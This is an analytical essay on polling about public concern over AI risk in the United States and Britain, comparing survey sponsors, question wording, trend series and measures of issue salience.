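A group that campaigns on AI risk has an interest in finding that the public is afraid of it, just as a software company would in finding enthusiasm. Any slant is more likely to come from the questions the sponsor chooses, what it tells people first, the answers it offers and the results it puts in the headline than from the interviewing. AIPI's first poll, for example, used YouGov, the same company that produced the extinction series.

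In January 2024, most of the main questions in the AI Policy Institute's polls apparently offered two sides and no way to decline to choose, since the published shares add up to 100%. A year later, the institute gave people a third option. When the AI Policy Institute (2025) described two types of policy that could help the United States keep its lead over China and asked which one people preferred, 45% chose export controls and security requirements, 25% chose subsidies and limited regulation, and 30% were not sure. If the unsure people had been forced to choose and had split like the rest, reported support for the first option would have been 64%, without any change in opinion.

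AIPI also often informs people before asking their opinion. Its December 2023 poll described the European Union's AI Act and then found that 48% supported passing it and 13% did not. Describing a proposal first is a legitimate way to learn how voters might react to it, but it reveals little about what they already think, because most Americans have never heard a summary of the Act.

But sponsors' results don't consistently match what each would like to find. In 2023, several groups asked about the speed of AI development. The Sentience Institute's result also appears beside AIPI's in *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey*. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, listed the results of two other pollsters, Public First and Data for Progress.

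| Pollster | For slower development | For faster development | Other answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIPI | 72% prefer slowing down | 8% prefer speeding up | — |
| Sentience Institute | 49% say the pace is too fast | 2.5% say it is too slow | 30% fine, 19% not sure |
| Public First | 33% would slow down | 11% would accelerate | 39% same pace |
| Data for Progress | 56% agree with a message for slowing | 35% agree with a message against | — |

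AIPI, an advocacy group, found the largest share in favor of slowing down, but the Sentience Institute's results were the most lopsided, with about 20 people calling the pace too fast for each one who called it too slow. The answer options explain much of the difference between the surveys. Public First included the current pace as an option, and 39% chose it. Data for Progress asked people to react to competing messages, so they saw arguments against slowing down that a plain question wouldn't have included.

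AIPI's question about concern and excitement produced results similar to Pew's. AIPI found 62% more concerned and 21% more excited, leaving 17% for all other answers. Pew started interviewing ten days after AIPI's poll ended and found 52% more concerned, 10% more excited, and 36% equally both. Both of AIPI's shares were about 10 points higher than Pew's, so concern led excitement by 41 points in AIPI's poll and 42 in Pew's. The similar leads suggest that AIPI did not slant its question toward fear.

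Organizations that asked nearly identical questions usually got similar answers, regardless of who funded the surveys. In its supplementary survey, the Sentience Institute repeated YouGov's question about a six-month pause in AI development and found 69.1% in favour, against YouGov's 69%. When it rewrote the question from the critics' point of view, support was still 65.9%. It also repeated YouGov's extinction question and found 51.5% concerned, against 46%. That gap may be partly due to the panel or to the many risk questions in the supplement.

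Rethink Priorities found 51% support for a pause, against 58% to 61% for YouGov's versions of the question. Rethink Priorities had deliberately toned down its wording by mentioning only "some" technology leaders behind the open letter and adding the view of others who disagreed. In June 2023 it found 59% agreeing with the extinction statement, 11 points fewer than in AIPI's poll of voters the next month. Both groups take AI risk seriously, so sympathy for the cause can't explain the difference. Rethink Priorities offered a neutral answer, which 12% chose, and surveyed all adults rather than only voters.

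The two research groups have also published findings that are awkward for people who campaign on AI risk. Rethink Priorities stressed that most Americans hardly worry about AI and warned that extreme proposals might have little mass appeal. The Sentience Institute recorded its own predictions and those of outside forecasters before seeing the 2021 results. The forecasters' median guess was that 24% would support a ban on sentient AI, but 58% did. Pauketat and colleagues also worried that rising fear of AI could make people less willing to protect machines that can suffer, which gives the institute a reason to dislike the trend it reported.

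A survey's bias matters little for measuring change if the bias stays constant. The Sentience Institute's surveys are therefore better suited to this purpose, because they kept the same questions and recruitment method. Rethink Priorities kept its question but changed its panel. AIPI could have created a useful series at little cost by repeating its concerned-or-excited question in the summer of 2024. A large fall in concern at that point would have been hard to reconcile with Pew's 51%.

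## Checks from other pollsters and from Britain

Several other pollsters, some of them in Britain, repeated questions about AI in 2023 and 2024. None found a fall in concern that passes the checklist for comparing waves. Most found little change, and one found slightly more unease. Their questions are mostly about AI in general, so they are a better check on Pew's and Gallup's results than on the fall in YouGov's extinction series.

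### A fall that came from switching surveys

In December 2023, the polling company Ipsos reported in *Some of Americans' concerns about AI are waning* that Americans were more trusting of AI, more excited by it and less nervous about it than in the summer. But the summer figures came from Global Advisor, an online survey that Ipsos runs in many countries, while the December figures came from its Consumer Tracker, a frequent poll of Americans only.

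Ipsos (2023) published the December results, and Ipsos (2024) lists the American answers from Global Advisor for both years. The table shows the percentage who agreed with each statement:

| Statement | Global Advisor, mid-2023 | Consumer Tracker, 5–6 Dec 2023 | Global Advisor, 19 Apr–3 May 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI products make me nervous | 63 | 59 | 64 |
| AI products make me excited | 36 | 39 | 34 |
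| AI products have more benefits than drawbacks | 37 | 40 | 39 |
| I trust AI not to discriminate | 38 | 43 | 41 |
| I trust companies that use AI to protect my data | 32 | 41 | 33 |

By December all five answers had moved in the reassuring direction, by 3 to 9 points. Another Consumer Tracker question helps show how much of this could be noise. Ipsos asked people 14 times between May and December 2023 how familiar they were with AI. The share who were familiar ranged from 64% to 73% with no clear trend, and it rose 7 points in the two weeks between mid-July and early August. With that much scatter, chance is an unlikely explanation only when two Tracker polls differ by about 7 points or more. Only trust in companies to protect personal data moved by more than that.

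That 9-point gain had almost disappeared by the spring of 2024, when Ipsos asked the question on Global Advisor again. Nervousness and excitement also returned to within 2 points of their mid-2023 levels. The two surveys probably reach different people or present the questions differently, although opinion could have softened over the winter and hardened again by April. Ipsos' *People are worried about the misuse of AI* reports that in the Tracker's January 2024 poll, 43% trusted AI tools not to discriminate, which matches the December figure and is higher than either Global Advisor figure.

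The two surveys differed on nervousness mainly in how many people gave an opinion. In both December and the following spring, 28% of Americans disagreed that AI products made them nervous. The share who said "don't know" was 12% in the Tracker and 8% in Global Advisor.

The January poll also repeated questions about the misuse of AI from about six months earlier, and Ipsos found worry "holding steady" on most of them. About three in four respondents were concerned, for example, that AI would erode data privacy, or that someone would use it to impersonate people and get confidential information. These answers don't fit the idea that American concern was falling at the end of 2023.

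### Nervousness and other feelings

Global Advisor is a better test of 2024 because Ipsos asked the same questions in the same survey in both years. The first wave ran in May and June 2023, around the time of the extinction statement, according to Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2024* (2024). By the next wave, nervousness had gone from 63% to 64% in the United States and from 65% to 64% in Britain. It should have dropped if alarm had peaked around the time of the statement and faded over the following year.

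The 2024 wave reached 23,685 adults under 75 in 32 countries, an average of 740 per country. With samples of about that size, the true change in American nervousness could be anywhere from a 4-point fall to a 6-point rise, and the change in British nervousness anywhere from a 6-point fall to a 4-point rise. A small decline is therefore possible in either country, but a drop as large as the 9 points in Gallup's harm series is unlikely.

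Average nervousness across countries fell from 52% to 50%, partly because the list of countries changed. China, where only 34% were nervous, and Switzerland joined in 2024. In the 30 countries with figures for both years, the average fell from 52% to 51%. Nervousness rose in 11 of them, fell in 16 and stayed the same in three.

The average had risen by 12 points in the 18 months before the 2023 wave, so Ipsos' series has much the same shape as Pew's. Ipsos suggested that the pause might mean nervousness had peaked because people were getting used to AI, or that it might rise again as the tools spread into schools, entertainment and work. Later waves show no clear movement either way. Ipsos' *Conflicting Global Perceptions around AI present Mixed Signals for Brands* (2025) puts the average at 53% across 30 countries, and the 2026 wave put it at 50% across 32.

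In 2026, 62% of Britons were nervous about AI, according to Ipsos' *The British reserve*, down only 3 points from 2023. Excitement fell much more, from 42% in 2023 to 38% in 2024 and 29% in 2026. People can evidently become less excited about AI without becoming more or less nervous about it, so falling excitement is poor evidence about concern.

In another pair of polls, by the research company Public First, British feelings about AI became slightly more negative. ITIF's *Brits More Optimistic Than Not About AI, But Worried About Jobs* (2024) reports that the 2024 sample was more than 2,000 adults. Dupont, Baron and colleagues (2024), who wrote up the results for Public First, found that people were around a fifth more likely to choose negative emotions about AI than a year earlier. That increase is relative, so an emotion chosen by 20% in 2023 would have reached about 24%, a rise only just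 larger than chance would easily produce.

Public First ran the poll with the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that favours wide adoption of AI and had no obvious interest in finding more unease. The share of people who said AI was developing faster than they had expected also rose by more than a third, to 54%. Few Britons seem to have thought progress was stalling, at least in the spring of 2024.

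The British government's tracker found little change in how people felt about AI. The research company Savanta interviewed 4,225 people online for it in August 2023 and 4,947 in July and August 2024, and asked them for one word that best described their feelings. *Public attitudes to data and AI* (2024), from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, lists "scary" as the most common answer in 2024, followed by "worried", and describes the words as not much different from those of 2023. Over the same year, though, the share of people using chatbots at least monthly for personal purposes rose from 34% to 40%.

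### Benefits weighed against risks

The government tracker also asked people to rate AI's impact on society from 0 to 10, but the published results are easy to misread. The 2023 infographic, CDEI's *Public Attitudes to Data and AI*, gives 14% positive and 25% negative, while the 2024 report gives 43% positive and 33% negative. Comparing these figures directly would wrongly suggest that optimism tripled in a year while pessimism also grew.

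The government had changed how it grouped the scores. In 2023, a positive answer meant 8 to 10 and a negative one 0 to 3. DSIT's *Infographic of key findings from the tracker survey* shows that in 2024 positive meant 6 to 10 and negative 0 to 4. The grouped figures therefore can't show whether opinion changed. If 29% of people chose 6 or 7 in 2024 and 8% chose 4, which is quite plausible, it did not.

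Britain's Office for National Statistics (ONS) has a series with a sounder sample, because it draws respondents at random from people who took part in its earlier surveys. It asks them whether AI will benefit them personally. In August 2025, 41% agreed, a share the ONS described as broadly stable since November 2023 (ONS, 2025).

But the share who neither agreed nor disagreed fell from 47% to 39% over the same period. Agreement hardly moved, so most of those 8 points must have gone to disagreement, which stood at 20% by August 2025. Britons seem to have become somewhat more sceptical of AI's benefits, though not necessarily more concerned.

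In the United States, Research!America, a nonprofit that promotes medical and health research, asked people to choose between two statements. One was that AI has tremendous potential to improve their lives, and the other was that it presents significant risks to their quality of life through lost jobs, lost privacy or abuse of data. Research!America's *As AI Becomes Mainstream, Public Opinion Shifts* (2026) reports these approximate results for the first and last of four waves:

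| Answer | First wave | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI could improve my life | 52% | 43% |
| AI presents significant risks | 33% | 49% |
| Not sure | 15% | 9% |

The 16-point rise in the share choosing risk would be statistically significant even if each poll had a margin of error of 10 points. Some of the increase came from people who had been unsure, but among those who picked a statement, the share choosing risk still rose from 39% to 53%.

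It is much less clear how much of the rise happened in 2024. The middle two waves took place in January 2024 and January 2025, but Research!America describes only a steady shift towards risk across the whole period. The article and its chart labels date the first wave to 2020, while a note under one chart dates it to August 2023. The note is probably right, since it gives the month of every wave, but if the first wave was in 2020, the rise could have happened well before the alarm of 2023. The series is evidence against a lasting loss of concern, but it provides little evidence about whether concern dipped during 2024.

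### Fear of extinction in Britain

YouGov's British polls provide a check on its American series about extinction. They ask people to pick up to three of the most likely causes of human extinction. In 2016, 5% of Britons picked robots or AI, and in February 2022, 7% did. YouGov (2023) found that the share had risen to 17% shortly after the extinction statement, an increase far too large to be chance.

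AI had moved up Britons' ranking of likely causes of human extinction, but it still trailed nuclear war (55%), climate change (38%) and pandemics (29%). The rise did not mean that Britons had become more afraid of extinction overall, since the share who thought an extinction event likely in their lifetime stayed at about one in ten.

The ranking also responds quickly to the news. On 21–23 January 2022, 43% of Britons picked nuclear war. After Russia invaded Ukraine the following month, YouGov found that 61% did, while the figures for every other cause were effectively unchanged. The 17% for AI could also have been a reaction to a few weeks of headlines, and only a later wave could show whether it lasted.

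YouGov repeated the survey with 2,225 adults on 20–21 January 2025, according to Field's *Likelihood of various human extinction events*. In *UK Public Opinion says Nuclear War is Biggest Threat of Extinction*, Shawcroft, a campaigner against nuclear weapons, reported that two-thirds now picked nuclear war. Shawcroft compared this with 2023, which suggests that YouGov didn't run the survey in between. The article mentioned climate change, pandemics and asteroids as competing fears but gave no share for AI. The British surveys therefore show the rise in 2023 but can't confirm or contradict the fall that YouGov found among Americans in 2024.

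Other British polls can't show whether concern fell in 2024, because they asked different questions. Rethink Priorities (2024) asked Britons that summer to name likely causes of extinction in their own words, and 9% named AI. People mention a danger less often when they have to think of it themselves than when they can pick it from a list, so the 9% is not evidence of a fall from 17%. In December 2025, YouGov found that 75% of Britons were concerned that AI could pose a threat to humanity.

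### Results for 2023 to 2024

In this table, "flat" means that any change was too small to distinguish from noise or that the pollster reported no material change.

| Series | Country | Waves compared | Direction | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ipsos, nervous about AI products | US | Mid-2023, spring 2024 | Flat | Could miss a change of about 5 points |
| Ipsos, nervous about AI products | Britain | Mid-2023, spring 2024 | Flat | Could miss a change of about 5 points |
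| Ipsos, "waning" concerns | US | Mid-2023, Dec 2023 | Down, but not comparable | Two different surveys, and no wave in 2024 |
| Ipsos, worry about misuse | US | Mid-2023, Jan 2024 | Flat | Ends in January 2024 |
| Research!America, benefit or risk | US | Aug 2023, Jan 2024, Jan 2025, Jan 2026 | Up by 2026, unclear for 2024 | Conflicting dates for the first wave |
| Dupont and colleagues, emotions about AI | UK | 2023, spring 2024 | Slightly up | Small change |
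| DSIT, one word for AI | UK | Aug 2023, Jul–Aug 2024 | Flat | Hard to quantify |
| DSIT, impact on society | UK | Aug 2023, Jul–Aug 2024 | Unknown | Different grouping of scores |
| ONS, AI will benefit me | Britain | Nov 2023 to Aug 2025 | Flat | Measures expected benefit, not concern |
| YouGov, top causes of extinction | Britain | Feb 2022, mid-2023, Jan 2025 | Up in 2023, unknown for 2024 | Ranks threats, and apparently has no wave in 2024 |

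## Separating salience from concern

Someone can believe that AI might end the human race and still go months without thinking about it. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, suggest three reasons why extinction by AI is easy to put out of mind. People avoid reminders of their own death, they underestimate exponential growth, and they engage less with dangers they can't relate to their own experience. All three come from general psychology research, not from experiments on AI. Avoiding thoughts of death can't be the whole explanation, because nuclear war would be just as deadly and people pick it more often than any other cause of extinction. Trippenbach and colleagues argue that images of Hiroshima and memories of the Second World War made nuclear war easier to relate to. If so, lack of experience probably matters more than fear of death.

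Researchers can measure salience in at least four ways:

1. Ask people to name the country's most important problem, without giving them a list.
2. Make them choose between AI and other issues or dangers.
3. Ask how much AI worries them in daily life.
4. Find out whether they act on their concern, for example by voting for a candidate because of AI or contacting an official.

AI tends to score low on these measures, but each of them also picks up something other than salience.

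### What makes an "important problem"

Political scientists often measure an issue's salience by the share of people who name it as the country's most important problem. Wlezien (2003), in *On the Salience of Political Issues*, argued that these answers combine the issue's importance, meaning how much weight a person gives it when judging politicians, with how bad things are, meaning the gap between what the person wants and what she is getting. Wlezien multiplies the two, and the issue with the highest product is the person's most important problem.

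Suppose a voter divides her attention among three issues, with weights that add up to 1, and rates how bad things are from 0 to 10:

| Issue | Importance | How bad things are | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prices | 0.5 | 6 | 3.0 |
| Health care | 0.2 | 5 | 1.0 |
| AI | 0.3 | 3 | 0.9 |

A respondent might tell a pollster that prices are the most important problem. If her concern about AI doubled, she could still give the same answer. If prices stopped rising and she became less concerned about them, she might switch to health care, even though her view of health care had not changed. A poll that records only her top answer would miss the rise in her concern about AI, and could wrongly suggest that she had become more concerned about health care.

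Extinction by AI scores especially low on this measure because it hasn't happened. Someone who considers it very important may still rate the present situation as tolerable, so the product of the two ratings is small. They would see a problem only if they objected to something that exists now, such as weak regulation.

Wlezien tested part of the argument on Americans' survey answers from 1973 to 2000. More people named the economy when economic indicators worsened, and more named foreign affairs when dislike of Russia grew. Changing conditions therefore explained some of the shifts in answers that other researchers had taken for changes in importance.

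Asking about the most important "issue" instead of "problem" barely helps separate salience from concern. Jennings and Wlezien (2011), in *Distinguishing between most important problems and issues?*, found that the two wordings produced very similar answers, and concluded that a good measure of importance "remains elusive". People may also understand the question differently. Johns (2010), in *Measuring issue salience in British elections*, distinguished the issue that matters most to respondents from the one they think tops the national agenda. In the 2005 British election, people often named issues prominent in the campaign without knowing much about them.

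### AI in Gallup's most-important-problem question

Gallup puts the open question to about 1,000 American adults by telephone nearly every month. Its results have no separate category for AI. The closest category, "advancement of computers/technology", has stayed at the bottom of the table.

Gallup (2024) recorded no mentions in that category in October or November 2023, and 1% in March and April 2024. A later file from Gallup (2024) shows less than half a percent in May and July, and none in June. Gallup (2026) found 1% in December 2025 and April 2026, and less than half a percent in every other month from January to July 2026. Gallup's *Most Important Problem* shows that the category had not risen above 1% by September.

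Other problems moved much more over the same period. The table shows the percentage of adults who named each one:

| Problem | Oct 2023 | Apr 2024 | Jan 2026 | Feb 2026 | Apr 2026 | Jul 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government or poor leadership | 19 | 18 | 32 | 29 | 28 | 28 |
| Immigration | 13 | 27 | 10 | 20 | 11 | 12 |
| Cost of living | 14 | 13 | 11 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| War in the Middle East | 1 | 2 | 1 | under 0.5 | 8 | 3 |
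| Environment or climate change | 3 | 2 | under 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Computers or technology | 0 | 1 | under 0.5 | under 0.5 | 1 | under 0.5 |

Mentions of immigration doubled between January and February 2026, then fell by almost half by April. Few Americans can have changed their basic view of immigration twice in three months, so the swing looks like a change in what was on their minds.

These figures can't show that AI lost salience in 2024. Mentions of technology were already at zero in the autumn of 2023, so they could not fall further, and the readings here begin after the alarm of that spring. The small rise to 1% doesn't show that salience grew either, because in a sample of 1,000, Gallup would round any count from about five to 15 people to 1%.

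The category also fits AI poorly, because it covers other technology and may miss people who worry about AI mainly for its effect on something else. A copywriter who fears that a chatbot will take her job might answer "jobs", and Gallup would presumably count her under unemployment.

The number of answers a pollster invites also affects the results. In AP-NORC's *2026*, a December 2025 poll by the Associated Press and the research organization NORC, respondents listed up to five issues the government should prioritize. Health care came up in 41% of replies and immigration in 44%. In Gallup's poll the following month, 5% named health care and 10% named immigration. Gallup asks for the single most important problem, and although it accepts more than one answer, most people evidently stop after one or two. An issue that many people would rank fourth or fifth can therefore hardly appear in Gallup's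 results.

### Today's problems and future dangers

The phrase "facing this country today" is another disadvantage for AI risk, as research on climate change shows. Yeager, Larson and colleagues (2011), in *Measuring Americans’ Issue Priorities*, randomly gave 906 members of a probability panel one of four versions of the question in September 2009. They then compared the first problem that each person mentioned:

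| Version of the question | Economy or unemployment | Global warming or the environment |
|---|---|---|
| Most important problem facing the country today | 49% | 1% |
| Most important problem facing the world today | 32% | 7% |
| Most important problem facing the world in the future | 21% | 14% |
| Most serious future problem for the world if nobody acts to stop it | 10% | 25% |

Random assignment makes the four groups comparable, so the wording must have caused nearly all of this difference. In a telephone survey two months later, 2% of respondents named the environment under the traditional wording, and 21% did under the last version. In the same survey, 76% said the federal government should put a lot or a great deal of effort into serious future problems.

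Like climate change, extinction by AI is a worldwide danger that lies mostly in the future, and some people may expect others to prevent it. Its 1% in Gallup's poll is therefore weak evidence that Americans consider it unimportant. But the parallel is limited, because AI still ranks low when pollsters ask specifically about human extinction, which is already a question about the world and the future.

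### How 46% and 4% can both be right

In April 2023, YouGov found 46% of Americans concerned that AI would end the human race. In the same month, Rethink Priorities found only 4% who considered AI the likeliest cause of human extinction. The two groups asked about several other aspects of AI risk, and the results run almost the whole way between those figures:

| Answer in April 2023 | Share | Pollster |
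|---|---|---|
| Very or somewhat concerned that AI will end the human race | 46% | YouGov |
| Extinction by AI is at least somewhat likely, with no time limit | 44% | YouGov |
| Worry at least a fair amount in daily life about AI's negative effects | 28% | Rethink Priorities |
| Extinction by AI is at least moderately likely within 50 years | 22% | Rethink Priorities |
| Extinction by AI is at least moderately likely within 10 years | 9% | Rethink Priorities |
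| AI is the likeliest cause of human extinction | 4% | Rethink Priorities |

Among 100 adults who answered both the first and the last question, 46 would be concerned about extinction by AI. Four of those 46 would consider AI the most likely cause, and the other 42 would think something else more likely, most often nuclear war. These answers are consistent, just as a homeowner can be concerned about burglary, flooding and fire but name only fire as the most likely to destroy the house.

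YouGov's second April poll listed nine possible causes of extinction, and AI ranked fifth for concern, behind nuclear weapons, world war, pandemics and climate change. The nine percentages add up to 418, so the average respondent was concerned about roughly four causes. Rethink Priorities let respondents choose only one cause, which was bound to lower most of the percentages.

Pandemics show the same effect. YouGov found that 53% of respondents were concerned that a pandemic would end humanity, but only 8% of Rethink Priorities' respondents picked one as the most likely cause. Americans had just lived through a pandemic that killed more than a million of them, so the 8% can hardly mean that they thought pandemics were harmless. For the same reason, the 4% who picked AI isn't evidence that the public thought AI was harmless.

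AI's share rises when people can choose more causes, but it remains well behind the leading ones. In the August 2025 YouGov poll that let people pick up to three causes, 16% included AI, about the same as an extreme volcanic eruption or tsunami (15%). People who gave an answer picked about 2.3 causes on average, so many could have added AI but didn't. The limit of three therefore does not fully explain AI's low rank.

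The share choosing AI also depends on the other options. Rethink Priorities found that 6% of Republicans and 3% of Democrats considered AI the most likely cause, and suggested that some Republicans who did not choose climate change had chosen AI instead. In the 2025 poll, 18% of Republicans and 12% of Democrats picked AI, while 12% of Republicans and 56% of Democrats picked climate change. That party gap on AI is too small to be significant in a sample of that size, but Republicans chose AI more often in both polls. If Democrats became less afraid of climate change, more of them might choose AI without becoming more afraid of AI.

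Rankings are a poor way to track concern. The share of YouGov respondents who were concerned about AI risk fell by 10 points between April 2023 and December 2024. If the people who stopped being concerned had always ranked nuclear war first, the share ranking AI first would have stayed at 4%.

### Daily worry and political action

The question about daily worry avoids most of these problems because respondents don't have to weigh AI against other issues. But Rethink Priorities acknowledged that the low level of worry is hard to interpret because it did not ask the same people how much they worried about other issues. Most Americans may also worry little about nuclear war from day to day.

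One possible reason AI weighs so little on people personally is that they expect its dangers to fall mostly on others. In October 2025, 403 Americans rated their concern about AI's effects on their own lives and on society for Travis M.'s *Study Report*, published by the website Clearer Thinking. Of these, 55% reported high concern for society and 35% for their own lives. While 43% were more concerned for society than for themselves, only 2.4% were more concerned for themselves.

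Actions seem like a stricter test of concern than survey answers, since writing to a senator takes more effort than ticking "very concerned". But people also need to know what to ask for and believe that asking will help, so someone can be very concerned and still do nothing. Trippenbach and colleagues note that three years of prominent warnings about extinction had not led to mass mobilization. When they tested messages on 1,063 people, those about jobs and children had the most potential to mobilize, and those about existential risk had the least in every demographic group. The lead author works for the Seismic Foundation, which wants to mobilize the public on AI and so has a reason to find out which messages work. However, a favourable reaction to a message doesn't show that someone will write a letter or vote.

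In June 2025, Trippenbach and colleagues surveyed about 2,000 people in each of the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. Respondents ranked the use of AI as less important than war, climate change, mental health and unemployment. Low salience therefore also appears outside the United States and with question wording different from Gallup's.

### AI as an election issue

In January 2024, the AI Policy Institute found that about three-quarters of voters preferred a candidate who supports regulating AI. That preference is weak evidence of how they would vote, because a voter may like a candidate's position on AI and still choose the opponent because of taxes or abortion.

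Voters' own ratings of how much an issue matters to them have a poor record as a measure of salience. If the ratings were accurate, a candidate's position on an issue should sway voters who call the issue important more than those who don't. Niemi and Bartels, in *New Measures of Issue Salience*, looked for this pattern in American election surveys from 1979 and 1980. They tried several question formats, samples and ways of coding the answers, but the ratings added little or nothing to explanations of how people voted. A poll in which many voters called AI "very important" would therefore be weak evidence that the issue affected an election.

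In the months before the November 2026 midterm elections, Gallup's technology category stayed at or below 1%. Nationally, AI was clearly not among the first problems that came to voters' minds. It may have mattered more in particular places, which Gallup can't detect because a sample of 1,000 includes only about 20 people from the average state. Candidates can also make an issue prominent during the campaign. As Johns found in Britain, people may then start naming it even if they know little about it.

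Researchers disagree about what low salience means for policy. Trippenbach and colleagues argue that when the public isn't paying attention, elites and institutions mostly determine what governments do, so broad but low-salience support for regulating AI has little effect. Research on public spending suggests this is too pessimistic. Jennings and Wlezien (2015) compared most-important-problem answers in the United States and Britain with people's preferences on spending. The two measured very different things, and relying on the first made governments look considerably less responsive to public opinion than they were. Politicians may therefore respond to what people want on an issue that few people name as the top problem. However, defence and health spending are long-established issues, so the finding may not apply to AI.

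### When attention moves on

In a 1972 essay on the environment, the economist Anthony Downs described an "issue-attention cycle" with five stages:

1. A problem exists and alarms experts, but the public takes little notice.
2. Some event makes the public suddenly aware of it, and people are both alarmed and confident that society can solve it.
3. People realize how much a solution would cost and who would have to give something up.
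4. Interest declines as some people get discouraged, others find the subject threatening and others get bored, while a newer issue enters the second stage.
5. The problem settles into a long period of lesser attention, with occasional revivals.

Downs thought the cycle was most likely when a problem didn't affect most people themselves, when its causes also benefited many people, and when it wasn't exciting enough to hold an audience. AI risk in 2023 met the first two conditions fairly well. It arguably didn't meet the third, since the end of the world is a dramatic subject, although it offers few images for television news.

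Downs's cycle mainly describes attention, and it doesn't imply that people return to their earlier views. He expected a problem in the fifth stage to receive more attention and concern on average than it had before the public discovered it. Pew's series is compatible with this, since concern about AI jumped in 2023 and then stayed at the higher level.

Some psychologists think people have a "finite pool of worry", so that when they worry more about one danger they worry less about others. If they are right, a war or a rise in prices could lower concern about AI even if nobody had heard anything reassuring about it. Good Authority, a political science website, makes the weaker claim that an economic crisis or pandemic might take immigration off voters' minds without easing their concerns about it.

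The Covid pandemic allowed researchers to test separately whether a new danger reduces attention to an older one, climate change, and whether it reduces concern about it. Oleg Smirnov and Pei-Hsun Hsieh reported in 2022 that Twitter users posted less about climate change as the pandemic worsened. Darrick Evensen and colleagues surveyed the same 1,858 people in Britain in April 2019 and June 2020, and found little sign that they had become less concerned about climate change. Matthew Sisco and colleagues compared attention and worry directly in a 2023 paper. They found that attention to climate change fell as attention to Covid rose, but worry about one did not reduce worry about the other.

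YouGov's British polls on extinction support the same conclusion. The share of respondents picking nuclear war jumped after Russia invaded Ukraine, but the shares picking other causes barely changed. This is striking because respondents could pick no more than three causes, which should have made a rise in one more likely to lower the others.

By 2020, many people had held firm views on climate change for years. Opinions about AI were newer in 2024 and may have been easier to displace. Even so, given these studies, it is unsafe to infer that people became less concerned about AI just because they were talking about something else.

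### Concern that the question creates

A sceptic would argue that many people form an opinion about AI risk during the interview, rather than already holding one as this comparison has assumed. If that is right, the low figures from open questions are closer to the truth, and the 46% is partly a result of asking people about AI risk.

People often answer survey questions about things they know nothing about. In 1980, George Bishop and colleagues described a survey in which about a third of respondents gave an opinion on a "Public Affairs Act" that the researchers had made up. John Zaller and Stanley Feldman argued in 1992 that even on real issues, most people answer from whichever half-remembered arguments and feelings come to mind, rather than from a settled opinion. Rethink Priorities recognized that its own survey might collect "pseudo-opinions", and already had a qualitative research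 project under way to learn how people think about AI risk.

YouGov's extinction data give the sceptic some support. Naming a specific cause of extinction seemed to raise concern, and one respondent in ten was at least somewhat concerned about all nine causes, including an alien invasion. Some of these people may say "concerned" whenever a pollster mentions something terrible. But even if none of them were counted as concerned, the figure for AI would fall only from 46% to about 36%.

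The answers also follow patterns that would be unlikely if respondents had just made them up. In the April 2023 poll, 60% of adults under 30 were concerned about extinction by AI, compared with 30% of those aged 65 and over. The same age groups did not differ on nuclear weapons or world war, so young people weren't agreeing with everything. Concern was also higher among people who used AI tools somewhat or very often (63%) than among people who never used them (37%), which is the opposite of what one would expect if concern came mainly from people who had never thought about AI.

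Respondents might also exaggerate their fear to avoid looking naive, or hide it to avoid looking unhinged. Rethink Priorities checked for this by asking people to guess what share of other Americans thought extinction from AI was at least moderately likely within 10 years. The median guess was 13%, slightly more than the 9% who said so themselves. This hints that some respondents hid their fear rather than exaggerating it, although people may be bad at guessing what others think.

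The Clearer Thinking study of October 2025 could have tested the sceptic's claim more directly. Travis M. asked participants about their general concern, had them rate 16 specific worries, and then asked about their general concern again. If a list of dangers creates concern, the second answers should show more concern than the first. Neither the full report nor Travis M.'s shorter version, *What's scaring people about AI?*, reports this comparison.

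The full report does include a different experiment, in which about half of the participants read only a one-sentence definition of each worry and the others also read a longer description with vivid examples. The longer descriptions raised average concern by 0.14 points on a scale from 0 to 4, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. Travis M. concluded that giving people more detail is unlikely to skew studies of concern much.

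That conclusion is reasonable about the effect of detail, but it doesn't resolve the sceptic's objection. Both groups had read the name and definition of every worry, so the experiment can't show what would have happened if nobody had mentioned them. The experiment was also small. The published distribution of scores suggests a standard deviation of about 0.9 points, which would make the margin of error on the difference about 0.18 points. The true effect could be zero or a rise of 0.3 points. Also, 74% of the participants said they had at least moderate knowledge of AI, so they were probably less likely than most people to be forming their opinions as they answered.

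A respondent can improvise "immigration" in answer to an open question as easily as she can improvise "somewhat concerned" in answer to a closed one. iMediaEthics' *Polling American Minds* argues that people who name the country's most important issue may be repeating an answer the media have made plausible, whether or not the issue matters in their own lives.

If Zaller and Feldman are right, salience and concern are harder to separate than the two definitions suggest. Someone who saw a report about AI and extinction on the morning of the survey has a frightening thought in mind when YouGov asks. A year later she may have no such thought in mind and answer "not very concerned", even though she has learned nothing that made AI seem safer. This could explain part of the fall in YouGov's extinction series. A pollster could check by asking respondents how often they had thought about the subject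 before the interview. If lost salience caused the fall, concern should have fallen less among people who often think about AI than among those who seldom do.

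## Whether fatigue or something else explains the pattern

For fatigue to explain the pattern, concern must have fallen, attention to AI danger must have dropped, and people must have come to think that progress had slowed. There is little evidence for the last two. The timing also counts against fatigue, because most of the fall in concern that Gallup and YouGov measured came before the reports of stalled progress.

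### News coverage and searches

No published count of news stories about AI danger appears to run from 2023 through 2025. Existing counts mostly cover the earlier boom. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024) compares English-language news sites in the six months before and after ChatGPT's release. The average rose from 132 articles a month to 842, and the share that framed AI as a danger rose from 37.7% to 44.8%. But the data end in mid-2023, when alarm was supposedly at its highest. The Conversation reported that in 2023, for the first time, newspaper articles mentioning the apocalypse touched on AI more often than on nuclear concerns, but that comparison also ends in 2023.

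Total AI coverage is a poor substitute for coverage of extinction risk, because little of it concerns extinction. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025) found existential risks in 9.0% of articles from Europe and the Middle East, the highest share of any region, and societal risks in about half of the coverage. *Setting the AI Agenda* (2024) found that Swedish articles about short-term risks multiplied from January 2023, while those about long-term risks increased only modestly. A newspaper could stop writing about extinction while its AI coverage kept growing, and a count of all AI stories would not show the change.

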